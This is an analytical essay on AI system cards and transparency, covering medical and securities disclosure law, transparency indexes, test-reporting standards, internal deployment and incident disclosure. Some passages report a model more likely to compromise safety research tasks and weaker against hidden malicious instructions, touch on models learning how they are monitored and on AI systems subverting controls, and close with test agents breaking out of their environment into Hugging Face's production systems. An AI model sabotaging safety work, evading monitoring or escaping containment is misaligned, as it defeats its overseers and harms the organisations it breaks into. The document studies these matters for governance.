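Medical law is the closest parallel, because courts had to decide how much an expert must tell someone who knows less. In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk with back pain, had a spinal operation and was paralysed after a fall in hospital the next day. His surgeon hadn't told him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. The surgeon thought disclosing the risk was bad practice because it might put patients off surgery they needed.

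When the D.C. Circuit decided *Canterbury v. Spence* in 1972, most American courts judged a doctor's failure to disclose a risk by asking whether doctors customarily disclosed it. The D.C. Circuit rejected that test. The judges doubted that any real custom existed, and feared that courts would mistake the absence of a custom for a custom of silence. They also held that the choice to have an operation belongs to the patient, so doctors can't decide by themselves what the patient needs to know. Under the court's test, a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding on the treatment.

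The UK Supreme Court reached much the same position in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician had a policy of not mentioning this risk, because most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean. The court held that the obstetrician should have told her. It observed that doctors' willingness to discuss risks doesn't come from medical learning, so judging disclosure by professional standards would allow differences that merely reflect how much each doctor respects patients.

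This point also applies to AI. Two developers with identical test results may publish very different amounts because one has more cautious lawyers, and readers can learn nothing about good science from the difference.

The British judges also considered objections that developers now raise in other forms: lack of time, defensive behaviour, and more frequent and less predictable lawsuits. They accepted that dropping the professional test would make litigation less predictable, but considered this acceptable in order to protect patients. They also said that a doctor who bombards a patient with technical information has not done her duty, and a 300-page system card could overwhelm ordinary readers in the same way.

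Both courts let doctors withhold information that would seriously harm the patient, but they kept the exception narrow. The American judges warned that a broader one might "devour the disclosure rule itself". The equivalent for AI is the security redaction. A developer's expertise deserves weight when the developer judges that a detail would help attackers, but much less when the developer fears that it would lead a regulator to delay a release, which is close to the obstetrician's reason for keeping quiet.

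But patients decide about their own bodies, and most people whom a frontier model might harm have no such choice. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes, individuals can't meaningfully "opt out" of AI's effects on society. The argument from self-determination therefore supports disclosure to users better than disclosure to regulators, who need information mainly to protect other people. A doctor can also talk privately with one patient and check that she has understood, whereas a developer publishes to customers, rivals and attackers at once. Doctors could also put figures on the risks in these two cases, but nobody has comparable rates for many of the most important dangers from AI.

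### What investors are entitled to know

Securities law is closer to AI in this respect, because one company discloses information to many readers. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), TSC's shareholders had to vote on selling its assets to National Industries, which already owned 34% of TSC's shares. One shareholder complained that the voting documents left out important facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

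The lower court had required disclosure of anything a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The justices thought this went too far, because managers afraid of liability would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". They instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact needn't be enough to change the vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. When in doubt, courts should lean towards the people the rule protects, partly because management controls what goes into the document.

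The facts show how the "total mix" works. The documents already disclosed National's 34% stake and that its nominees held five of the ten board seats, so the justices wouldn't rule that the missing detail about the chairman was so obviously important that no trial was necessary. Similarly, an extra test score may add little to a system card that already has ten similar scores, but a lot to a card that has none.

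The court has also resisted turning this test into a simple threshold. As the law firm Proskauer explains, the justices in 2011 rejected a drug manufacturer's argument that reports of side effects should count as material only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. A developer should likewise be slow to dismiss a rare model behaviour just because it appears in a tiny share of tests.

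The *TSC* standard is tighter than asking whether information "could" change a decision, and the needs-based benchmark would benefit from adopting it. But each group of outsiders would need its own version of the "reasonable shareholder". The shareholders in *TSC* were making one decision with broadly the same financial interest, whereas a regulator, a hospital and a breached company are making different decisions. A fact that barely affects a developer's share price may be vital to the hospital.

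### Combining the two

Peer practice still matters in all of these fields. The D.C. Circuit accepted professional custom as evidence and gave it more weight when the question involved medical judgment. The rules in *TSC* required every company to disclose specific items, such as a recent change of control, and also imposed a general duty not to omit material facts.

A similar hybrid for AI would have a needs-based minimum with best practice above it. The regulator would list the information it needs for its decisions, say which decision each item serves, and make disclosure of those items compulsory. For everything else, a developer would compare itself with the most forthcoming developer of a similar model, and either match its disclosure or explain the difference. In the five-developer example, C would be part of the minimum. Even if only one developer still disclosed B, the others would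 have to disclose it too or give a good reason not to. Developers could drop A by explaining that the test is obsolete.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a related approach for safety rules in general, in which federal agencies would have the authority to set formal standards. These standards could identify best practices emerging from industry commitments and include minimum safety measures. But if an agency based a disclosure minimum only on those commitments, it would reproduce the gap at C. The approach Wiener's office described, in which the law adopts promises that companies have already made, has the same problem. It stops companies from backing out of those promises but doesn't cover anything they never promised.

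A minimum can also be too weak and stay that way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes the first American cigarette warning, a single line introduced in 1966 saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. Frontier developers will have a similar interest in a short list of required disclosures, and once it is law they can cite their compliance as proof that they have disclosed enough. A regulator that can add items without new legislation, as New York's new office may be able to, can more easily correct a weak list, provided it has enough technical staff to know what is missing.

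## How much do system cards leave out?

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic count of what developers disclose ("foundation model" means roughly the same as general-purpose model). The third edition, from December 2025, appears to be the latest, so its scores describe models that their makers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The scores also reflect everything a company has made public about its main model, including usage policies and answers to the researchers' questionnaire, not just its system card.

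### The Stanford index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, giving one point for each item on which a company disclosed enough. Thirty-four items concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its tests, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its use after release. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

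The index gave no points for vague answers. When the researchers asked how OpenAI processes its training data, the company quoted a line from the o3 card about "rigorous filtering". The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, scores that answer zero. Its example of a good answer lists six specific steps, including removing duplicates and text that also appears in the tests used to evaluate the model.

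The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but the frontier developers did much worse. The table also shows their grades for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts judged evidence up to 3 June 2026. (The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.)

| Developer | Stanford score, December 2025 | Change from 2024 | Future of Life Institute grade, July 2026 |
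|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | B+ |
| Google | 41 | −6 | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | B− |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | D+ |
| xAI | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | D |

None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computing power the final training run took. Companies earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing the size and make-up of their training data.

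Companies also said less about risks than about abilities. Twelve published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba didn't name the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked.

The total scores hide this difference because every item counts equally. Disclosing how much water training used earns the same point as testing for risks before release. Anthropic earned 3 of the 34 points for what went into its model, so it must have earned 43 of the other 66. That low score would matter more to a copyright lawyer than to an official worried about biological weapons.

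Wan and colleagues attribute much of the secrecy about data and computing power to copyright lawsuits and competition. Google told them that exact computing figures, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. For 27 items, Anthropic replied only that the information was proprietary. Google's argument is stronger for computing power than for, say, the names of outside evaluators.

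### Did disclosure really decline?

Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the researchers had rewritten most of the index between the two editions. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the rest became stricter. The 2025 edition also added four companies, all of which scored below most of the others.

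Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers compiled reports for six companies that refused, and these scored about half as high as the reports companies wrote themselves, partly because companies can reveal unpublished facts in their own reports and partly because secretive companies are less likely to take part. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which could by itself explain its five-point drop.

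Several companies did disclose less, although the 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Its GPT-4 card described how it warned, suspended and banned people who misused its models, while the o3 card said far less about enforcement. Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it trained on and gave only the total hours they ran. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower the second time.

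### A second index with a different answer

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, weighted safety much more heavily. Their scorecard gives 25% of the points to safety evaluations, such as tests for deception and resistance to misuse, and 20% to critical risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Software searched the web for each model's documentation, and three AI models then classified each topic by majority vote as covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

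xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most other providers fell below 60%. The biggest losses were in deception, hallucinations (confident false statements) and child safety. Each of these topics is worth four points per model, so the 50 models could have earned 200 points on each. They lost 148, 124 and 116. Most of those models came from outside the leading labs, however, so these losses say little about frontier system cards. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, for instance, included tests for deception.

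xAI's result is the most puzzling, since the same company scored 14 out of 100 on the Stanford index. Stanford scored Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues studied documentation for the later Grok 4.1, which covers misuse and refusals at length. Their scorecard also gives little weight to computing power and energy, on which xAI disclosed almost nothing. Part of the gap therefore probably reflects better documentation, and part reflects different ideas of what matters.

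But xAI's 80% is hard to reconcile with the D it received from the Future of Life Institute's panel in 2026. The experts could judge whether an evaluation was any good, while the AI judges only checked whether the documentation described it in detail. The Atlas is also inconsistent, describing 23 topics in its text but listing 36 in its scoring table. It is a cheap way to find blank sections across hundreds of models, but a weak basis for calling any one developer transparent.

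### Four kinds of gap

A developer can publish no document, publish one late, leave out a topic, or report a result without the method that readers need to judge it. These problems have different remedies, so a single transparency score isn't much help in choosing among them.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model wasn't a frontier model. The same month, Meta released Llama 4 with a model card but, according to Stanford HAI, no technical report. OpenAI's explanation had some logic, because a small update may not create new dangers, but it let the company decide which models qualified as frontier models. SB 53 now defines them by a threshold of computing power.

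Many AI agents, which are products that use a model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, still have no system card of their own. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that researchers who indexed these products found only four with one. The researchers considered thirteen of the agents to have frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those thirteen disclosed any safety evaluations. The underlying model's card doesn't fill this gap, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions.

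Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, which it justified by calling the release experimental. It published a short card in April and a fuller version on 27 June. British lawmakers later questioned whether the delay had broken Google's public commitments. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and added one in August. In both cases, people were already using the model while outsiders waited for the safety results, and the card came too late to help anyone decide whether to adopt the model at launch.

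All three companies documented their next major models (Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4.1). Meta has since published a more detailed safety framework. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about what the documents contain.

The Future of Life Institute found no data in xAI's evaluations on how well its models can do AI research. A model with this ability could speed up the development of more dangerous models. If xAI never ran such tests, better reporting alone wouldn't supply the missing data.

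*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of results reported without methods. It examines how the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro presented tests of chemical and biological knowledge. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which would lead a reader to conclude that the new model was no better. OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's maker, SecureBio, ran a harder version that requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

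OpenAI disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so this wasn't concealment. But the report didn't warn readers that the easier version might be unable to show an improvement. The reported number was accurate, but an official using it to decide whether o3 needed stronger safeguards than o1 could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

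Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison favors the model. Google's chart showed steady improvement, but adding the expert scores suggested that the model might give real help to someone without expert training.

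### When a long card isn't enough

Indexes like these could encourage developers to write more instead of writing something useful. A badly designed test can be fully documented, but a developer might still present a high score for completeness as proof that its tests were good. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a scoring system for test documentation, warns of this and calls it "safetywashing."

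The Stanford index partly guards against this by giving no points for vague statements. Companies' answers grew longer over the years while their scores fell, so longer answers don't by themselves earn higher scores. But the index doesn't measure whether a disclosed test was demanding. It also gives some points when a company admits it doesn't know something, for example because its cloud provider hasn't supplied energy figures. That's reasonable if the aim is honesty, but readers still don't get the figures.

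Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the models' size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. These omissions probably matter less to a safety regulator than how the card presents some of its findings.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The card includes a British government test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 also became worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula's researchers concluded that Anthropic gave these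 declines little emphasis under a reassuring headline, though any checklist would give the company full credit for disclosing them.

This criticism is reasonable, although emphasis is partly a matter of judgment, and outsiders know about the sevenfold increase only because Anthropic published it. A short list, near the front, of every safety measure that got worse would be a fairer remedy than a longer card. Experienced readers already want something similar. Because new cards now appear so often, a LessWrong review of the next one, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, concentrates on what has changed.

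Simula also criticised Anthropic for adding a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. According to the changelog that Anthropic added on 11 June, two days after release, an earlier version of the card had described this safeguard, which concerned language model development. The revised safeguard instead switches to another Anthropic model. People who read the original card could have learned of the first version, but users who got a weaker answer could not tell that the safeguard was the reason.

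### Which gaps does each benchmark reveal?

Reed and colleagues' study is a real version of the five-developer example. They checked the three reports against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard they had helped write for what outside experts need to interpret a test. Of 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report. On the virology test, for example, Google gave the margin of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Comparing the three reports is enough to find these gaps, and each company could fix its own by reporting what a rival already does.

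No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question from its tests, fully described how the company had tried to bring out the model's abilities, or specified what results would have changed its conclusion. Without that last disclosure, a regulator can't tell whether any test result could have stopped a release. Comparing the three companies with each other wouldn't reveal the omission, because all of them made it.

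The study covers only three reports from spring 2025, and reporting may have improved since then. The standard was also published after those reports, and some of its criteria involve judgment. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports for being among the most detailed, which makes the result more striking.

Simula's comparison shows the same pattern. Outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's best results because they depend on private testing software, very large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic looks normal beside its peers. Anthropic discloses more than they do about contamination, meaning test material that leaked into a model's training data. But Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped giving some details about contamination that its earlier cards included. A comparison with peers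 alone would miss this omission, which suggests that any peer-based rule should also compare a developer's card with its previous one.

What a best-peer rule requires also depends on who counts as a peer. Anthropic earned points on 13 Stanford items where OpenAI earned none, and the reverse was true of two, so each could learn from the other. But if IBM counts as a peer, the rule would require disclosure on at least 95 of the 100 items. Frontier developers could fairly object that IBM's model cost about $10 million to build and that IBM sells to businesses, which demand this kind of information.

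Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid very low scores but have little reason to aim for high ones. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored between 31 and 46. If that explanation is right, comparisons among frontier developers will keep raising the lowest scores towards the middle but won't raise the middle much.

Model cards also leave out information that businesses need when they adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These businesses take over much of the responsibility for a model's safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card that would state whether humans or other AI models supplied the feedback in safety training, how much of the AI feedback humans checked, and which failures the developer knows about.

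Confidential Model Reports give the AI Office some of what system cards leave out, including details of how developers try to bring out a model's abilities, but they don't help Cal OES or outside researchers.

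## What would a system card need to contain to serve regulators and outside experts?

Current system cards are weakest on the methods behind test results and on how developers use their own models. Researchers have drafted detailed disclosure lists for both. STREAM, the standard that Reed and colleagues applied to three model reports, covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and Charnock and colleagues' list covers internal deployment. Kolt and colleagues propose who should receive which information.

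### Reporting a dangerous-capability test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how the developer tried to bring out the model's ability, the results, a comparison with humans, and the developer's conclusions. It was written by people at organisations including METR, GovAI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, who consulted 23 experts, some of them at frontier developers. A card earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. For example, it earns half a point for including one test question with a sample answer, and a full point if it also states whether that question is typical.

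STREAM gives a system card credit only for information in the card itself, because outsiders need the evidence in one place. For example, a card gets no credit for a test's human scores if they appear only in the academic paper that introduced the test. STREAM grades the reporting rather than the test, so a bad test can earn full marks if the card describes it well.

The standard includes invented extracts from system cards, several about a fictional model called Apex 2.7. Each extract illustrates a separate criterion, but the table below combines some of them into one imaginary test in which the model answers 48 questions about laboratory procedures and scores 47.3%.

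| Detail | Entry in the imaginary card | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The released model and an earlier snapshot | An early snapshot may be weaker than the model people use |
| Safeguards | Tested with and without them | A low score may come from refusals, which an attacker might get around |
| Effort to bring out full ability | 47.3% in the standard set-up; 52.6% with supporting software; 63.7% with that software, more time and the best of five answers | Skilled users may make the same effort |
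| Number of attempts | Five runs in the standard set-up, the best scoring 68.8% | The average shows typical behaviour, and the best run shows what the model can sometimes do |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5% | Small differences between scores may be chance |
| Human baseline | 15 experts averaged 62%, with eight hours and internet access | A score means little without a comparison, and rushed experts would make the model look too strong |
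| Threshold | Below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability; 60% or more calls for further tests | A threshold that the developer registers in advance is hard to move afterwards |

If the card gave only the first score, a regulator would conclude that the model was well below the threshold. But with more effort the same model scores 63.7%, slightly above the average expert. The confidence interval for that score runs from 58.9% to 68.5%, so it doesn't prove that the model has the dangerous ability. But it warrants the further tests the developer promised, and gives a regulator who had accepted the first score a reason to wait for them.

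The number of attempts matters just as much in real tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts at the UK AI Security Institute. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. If it were 30%, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once. A card that said the model usually fails this test would therefore be accurate but still mislead a network's defenders.

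A developer should also state what combination of results would have changed its overall conclusion about the model. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined did this concretely. In one of STREAM's examples, a developer moves a model to a higher risk tier if it meets at least three of five conditions, such as beating the average expert on two tests or raising novices' success rate by 30 percentage points. The developer gives these conditions to British and American government institutes before testing starts. STREAM also requires the card to state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. If the team had only one afternoon, the results probably had little influence on the decision.

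### Attackers, leaked tests and cost

A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help attackers do the same. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore lets developers leave sensitive details out of the public card if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. But this prevents other experts from catching mistakes that the body missed. Reed and colleagues note that testing before release is sometimes done under severe time pressure, which makes a wider pool of reviewers more valuable.

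Published questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well from memory. Reed and colleagues think a developer could publish a single example question and keep most of the benefit of a private test. They point to a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, and these abilities would call for quite different levels of concern. The developer could black out the dangerous parts of the example and still show how hard the question was.

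Models might also learn from published documents how their developers monitor them. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic described some weaknesses only in the unredacted version of its risk report, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This is a better reason for secrecy than embarrassment, but outside researchers still can't help fix a weakness they have never heard of. Developers could also easily overuse this reason, because almost any description of a safeguard could in principle teach a model something.

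Cost is a weaker objection to better test reports. In STREAM's own sample answers, a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Recruiting experts for a human comparison costs more, but in the standard's example, 15 experts earning $200 an hour for up to eight hours would cost at most $24,000 before bonuses, which is very little for a frontier developer. A developer can also omit the comparison if it explains why and offers another way to interpret the score. Finding suitable experts in the weeks before a release may be harder than paying them.

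### Reporting internal deployment

A system card published at release can't cover a model that the developer never releases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Developers may also use a model internally for a long time before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

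Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. This definition is broader than the usual one, which covers only models that outsiders can't use. It is more useful to a regulator because a faulty model that writes training code can damage its successors whether or not customers have access to it.

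Their 15 example disclosures fall into four categories:

- Capabilities: how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, where they are much stronger than public models, and what share of the computing power for running models internally goes to them.
- Usage: which tasks the models do, whether they usually run without human steering for seconds, hours or days, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.
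- Safety mitigations: how the developer monitors and restricts the models, how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and how the models score on tests of misalignment and of how easily humans can monitor them.
- Governance: which uses the developer forbids, who has access, what rules apply to staff, which warning signs it looks for and how it would respond, and how it reviews these practices.

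Charnock and colleagues would start with four items they consider valuable and fairly easy to provide: the warning signs and planned responses, the capability gap between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that a human expert reviews.

This shorter list leaves out the share of computing power, which seems right because the figure is sensitive and easy to misread. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an example. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical cyber abilities. Over the next week, OpenAI's reinforcement learning work used 59.2% less computing power on Astra-class models but 17.2% more on other models, and the increase offset about 85% of the fall. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have thought that OpenAI had cut this work sharply, when it had mostly moved the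 computing power to other models.

The share of changes that humans review can mislead too, because a person can approve work without understanding it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make this point in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They cite Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a human supervises and approves the result. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A developer could therefore truthfully report that humans approve every change even if they hardly read any of them, so regulators need the review methods as well as the percentage.

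As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question staff about selected pieces of work, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Staff would have to answer without AI help, and if they failed, work on that piece would stop until they could explain it. A regulator would learn more about human control from a card that reported how often staff passed than from the approval rate alone.

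Some developers already publish more about internal use than the laws require. By mid-August 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. Over half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had still needed at least one human intervention. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products as of May. But Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither company has proposed a level at which such figures would trigger limits. Like test scores, these figures need a threshold, because without one a regulator could watch them rise and not learn at what point the developer thought it should slow down.

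Charnock and colleagues also worry that once developers' internal rules are public, a company with weak controls will excuse them by pointing to a rival with weaker ones. This is another reason to ask each developer which findings would make it change course, since it can't answer that question by citing a rival's behaviour.

### Deciding who sees what

Kolt and colleagues divide information into three categories:

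| Category | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data and techniques, computing power, upcoming training runs, usage statistics | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Governments, independent experts, and developers that also contribute |
| Mitigations | Alignment techniques, safeguards, monitoring, security standards, staff screening | Governments, independent experts, and developers that also contribute |

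On cybersecurity, for example, only governments would learn where a developer trains its models and which known software flaws it has decided to tolerate. Governments, experts and other developers would all see the results of attempts to break into its systems. Governments could divide the information further, sending evidence of a dangerous biological ability to a biosecurity agency rather than to every department in the scheme.

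The categories overlap, as Kolt and colleagues concede. An alignment technique is a safeguard, but it can also contribute to a model's capabilities. Internal deployment makes the categories even harder to separate. A full description of how a developer monitors its coding agents would help experts look for weaknesses, but it would also show rivals where in the training process the agents work. The receiving government should settle doubtful cases, because developers that classified such information themselves could label anything awkward as "development" and keep it from the experts.

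The scheme also gives the public little beyond the cards that developers already publish. Developers can publish more if they hold back the most sensitive parts. They can do this in several ways, each with a drawback.

Summaries protect trade secrets best. A developer can say that its models generate training data without revealing which stage of training uses the data. But a summary often omits the reasoning an expert would need to disagree with it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February risk report using non-public material. METR objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. A reader who had only Anthropic's conclusion could not have found that flaw.

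Delayed publication suits information that soon loses its commercial value. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators immediately which model family an internal model belongs to, and the public a little later. The public version may then come too late to influence decisions. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered a month's lag long at the current pace of AI. A month hardly matters to a researcher studying test methods, but it could matter a great deal to a regulator deciding whether a model should keep writing training code, so the delay shouldn't apply to regulators.

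Confidential annexes let a few readers see the full argument. Anthropic showed METR every redacted passage of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. For its later report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised the redacted text to "some external reviewers" and planned to ask them the same question. This is a useful check on excessive secrecy, but everyone else has to trust reviewers whom the developer may have picked. In April 2026, Anthropic partly addressed this by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, the power to approve its choice of reviewers.

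Industry-wide averages could reduce the pressure on rivals to speed up, because no company would learn how far ahead another was. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that governments collect some figures in confidence, possibly as industry averages, such as how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems try to subvert their developers' controls. But averages hide the companies that most need attention. If experts reviewed 90% of training changes at four developers and 10% at a fifth, the average would be a fairly reassuring 74%. Averages may therefore be good enough for the public, but a regulator needs each company's figure.

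It is hard to know how much a disclosure would speed up a race. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published figures that should worry any competitor, and OpenAI wants the law to make companies publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Even if those figures also serve as advertising, the companies can't easily argue that all disclosure about automated research is too dangerous.

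Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate the cost of their proposals. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a developer has to list all its internal models and set up a reporting process. For later reports, developers could reuse material from system cards and from the confidential summaries that state laws require. Repeated testing would cost more, because testing a model on long research tasks takes a lot of computing power and is hard to do reliably.

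### When to update a card

The simplest reason to update a card is to correct an error. On 3 June 2026, six days after the date on its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the stated conditions of one test. The model had an unlimited budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, rather than a limit of one million. Such a difference can matter. In STREAM's invented example, a bigger budget and other extra effort raised the score by 16 points. Anthropic listed the correction at the front of the card, where returning readers could find it.

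A developer should also update a card when it learns that a safeguard hasn't worked as described. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report on 14 August, about four months after it ended. But a customer or official who had relied on a model's card might never open a separate 186-page report. A short note in each affected model's card would be easier to find.

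Models can also become more capable after release, as users find better ways to work with them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to predict how much a model's performance will improve over the next three to six months through better techniques and tools. For models that anyone will be able to download, developers must also forecast the next 12 to 24 months. Gains that exceed the forecast would be a good trigger for updating the card. If a card forecast a modest gain and users achieved a much larger one within weeks, the developer would need to reconsider its conclusion about risk.

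Internal deployment has no release date to prompt an update. Charnock and colleagues want a report at least every 90 days, and sooner after a "significant change", though they admit that this term needs a clearer definition. They favour a proposal by Maheshwari and colleagues to require a new report whenever a change undermines the developer's published safety case, its structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. A large gain in ability would require a full report, but if little had changed, a page confirming that the argument still holds might be enough. Charnock and colleagues would also require a report when a model is given any new privileged task, even if the developer thinks its safety case covers it. The 90-day deadline is still needed as a backstop because developers would be judging whether their own arguments had failed.

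These reports probably belong in a separate document. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a broader risk report, such as its *Risk Report* (2026), every three to six months. A model like Model 2, which may never have a card, can then still appear in a public document. When a change to either document affects a conclusion about risk, the developer should tell regulators and business customers directly, because few of them will reread hundreds of pages to find one corrected sentence.

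## How have developers disclosed incidents, and how quickly?

Several times in 2026, AI models broke into other organisations' computers, mostly while developers or outside laboratories were training or testing them. Developers couldn't choose the timing of these incidents, as they can with a system card. Outsiders had to wait for the developer to notice the incident and tell the affected organisation, and for someone to tell the public. These waits varied greatly in length, even between incidents at the same company.

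### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where companies and researchers store AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents powered by two OpenAI models broke into part of its production systems. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, in an environment designed to keep them off the open internet. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents broke in while trying to solve the test's tasks. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

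Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, without knowing who was behind it. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), it also reported the attack to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

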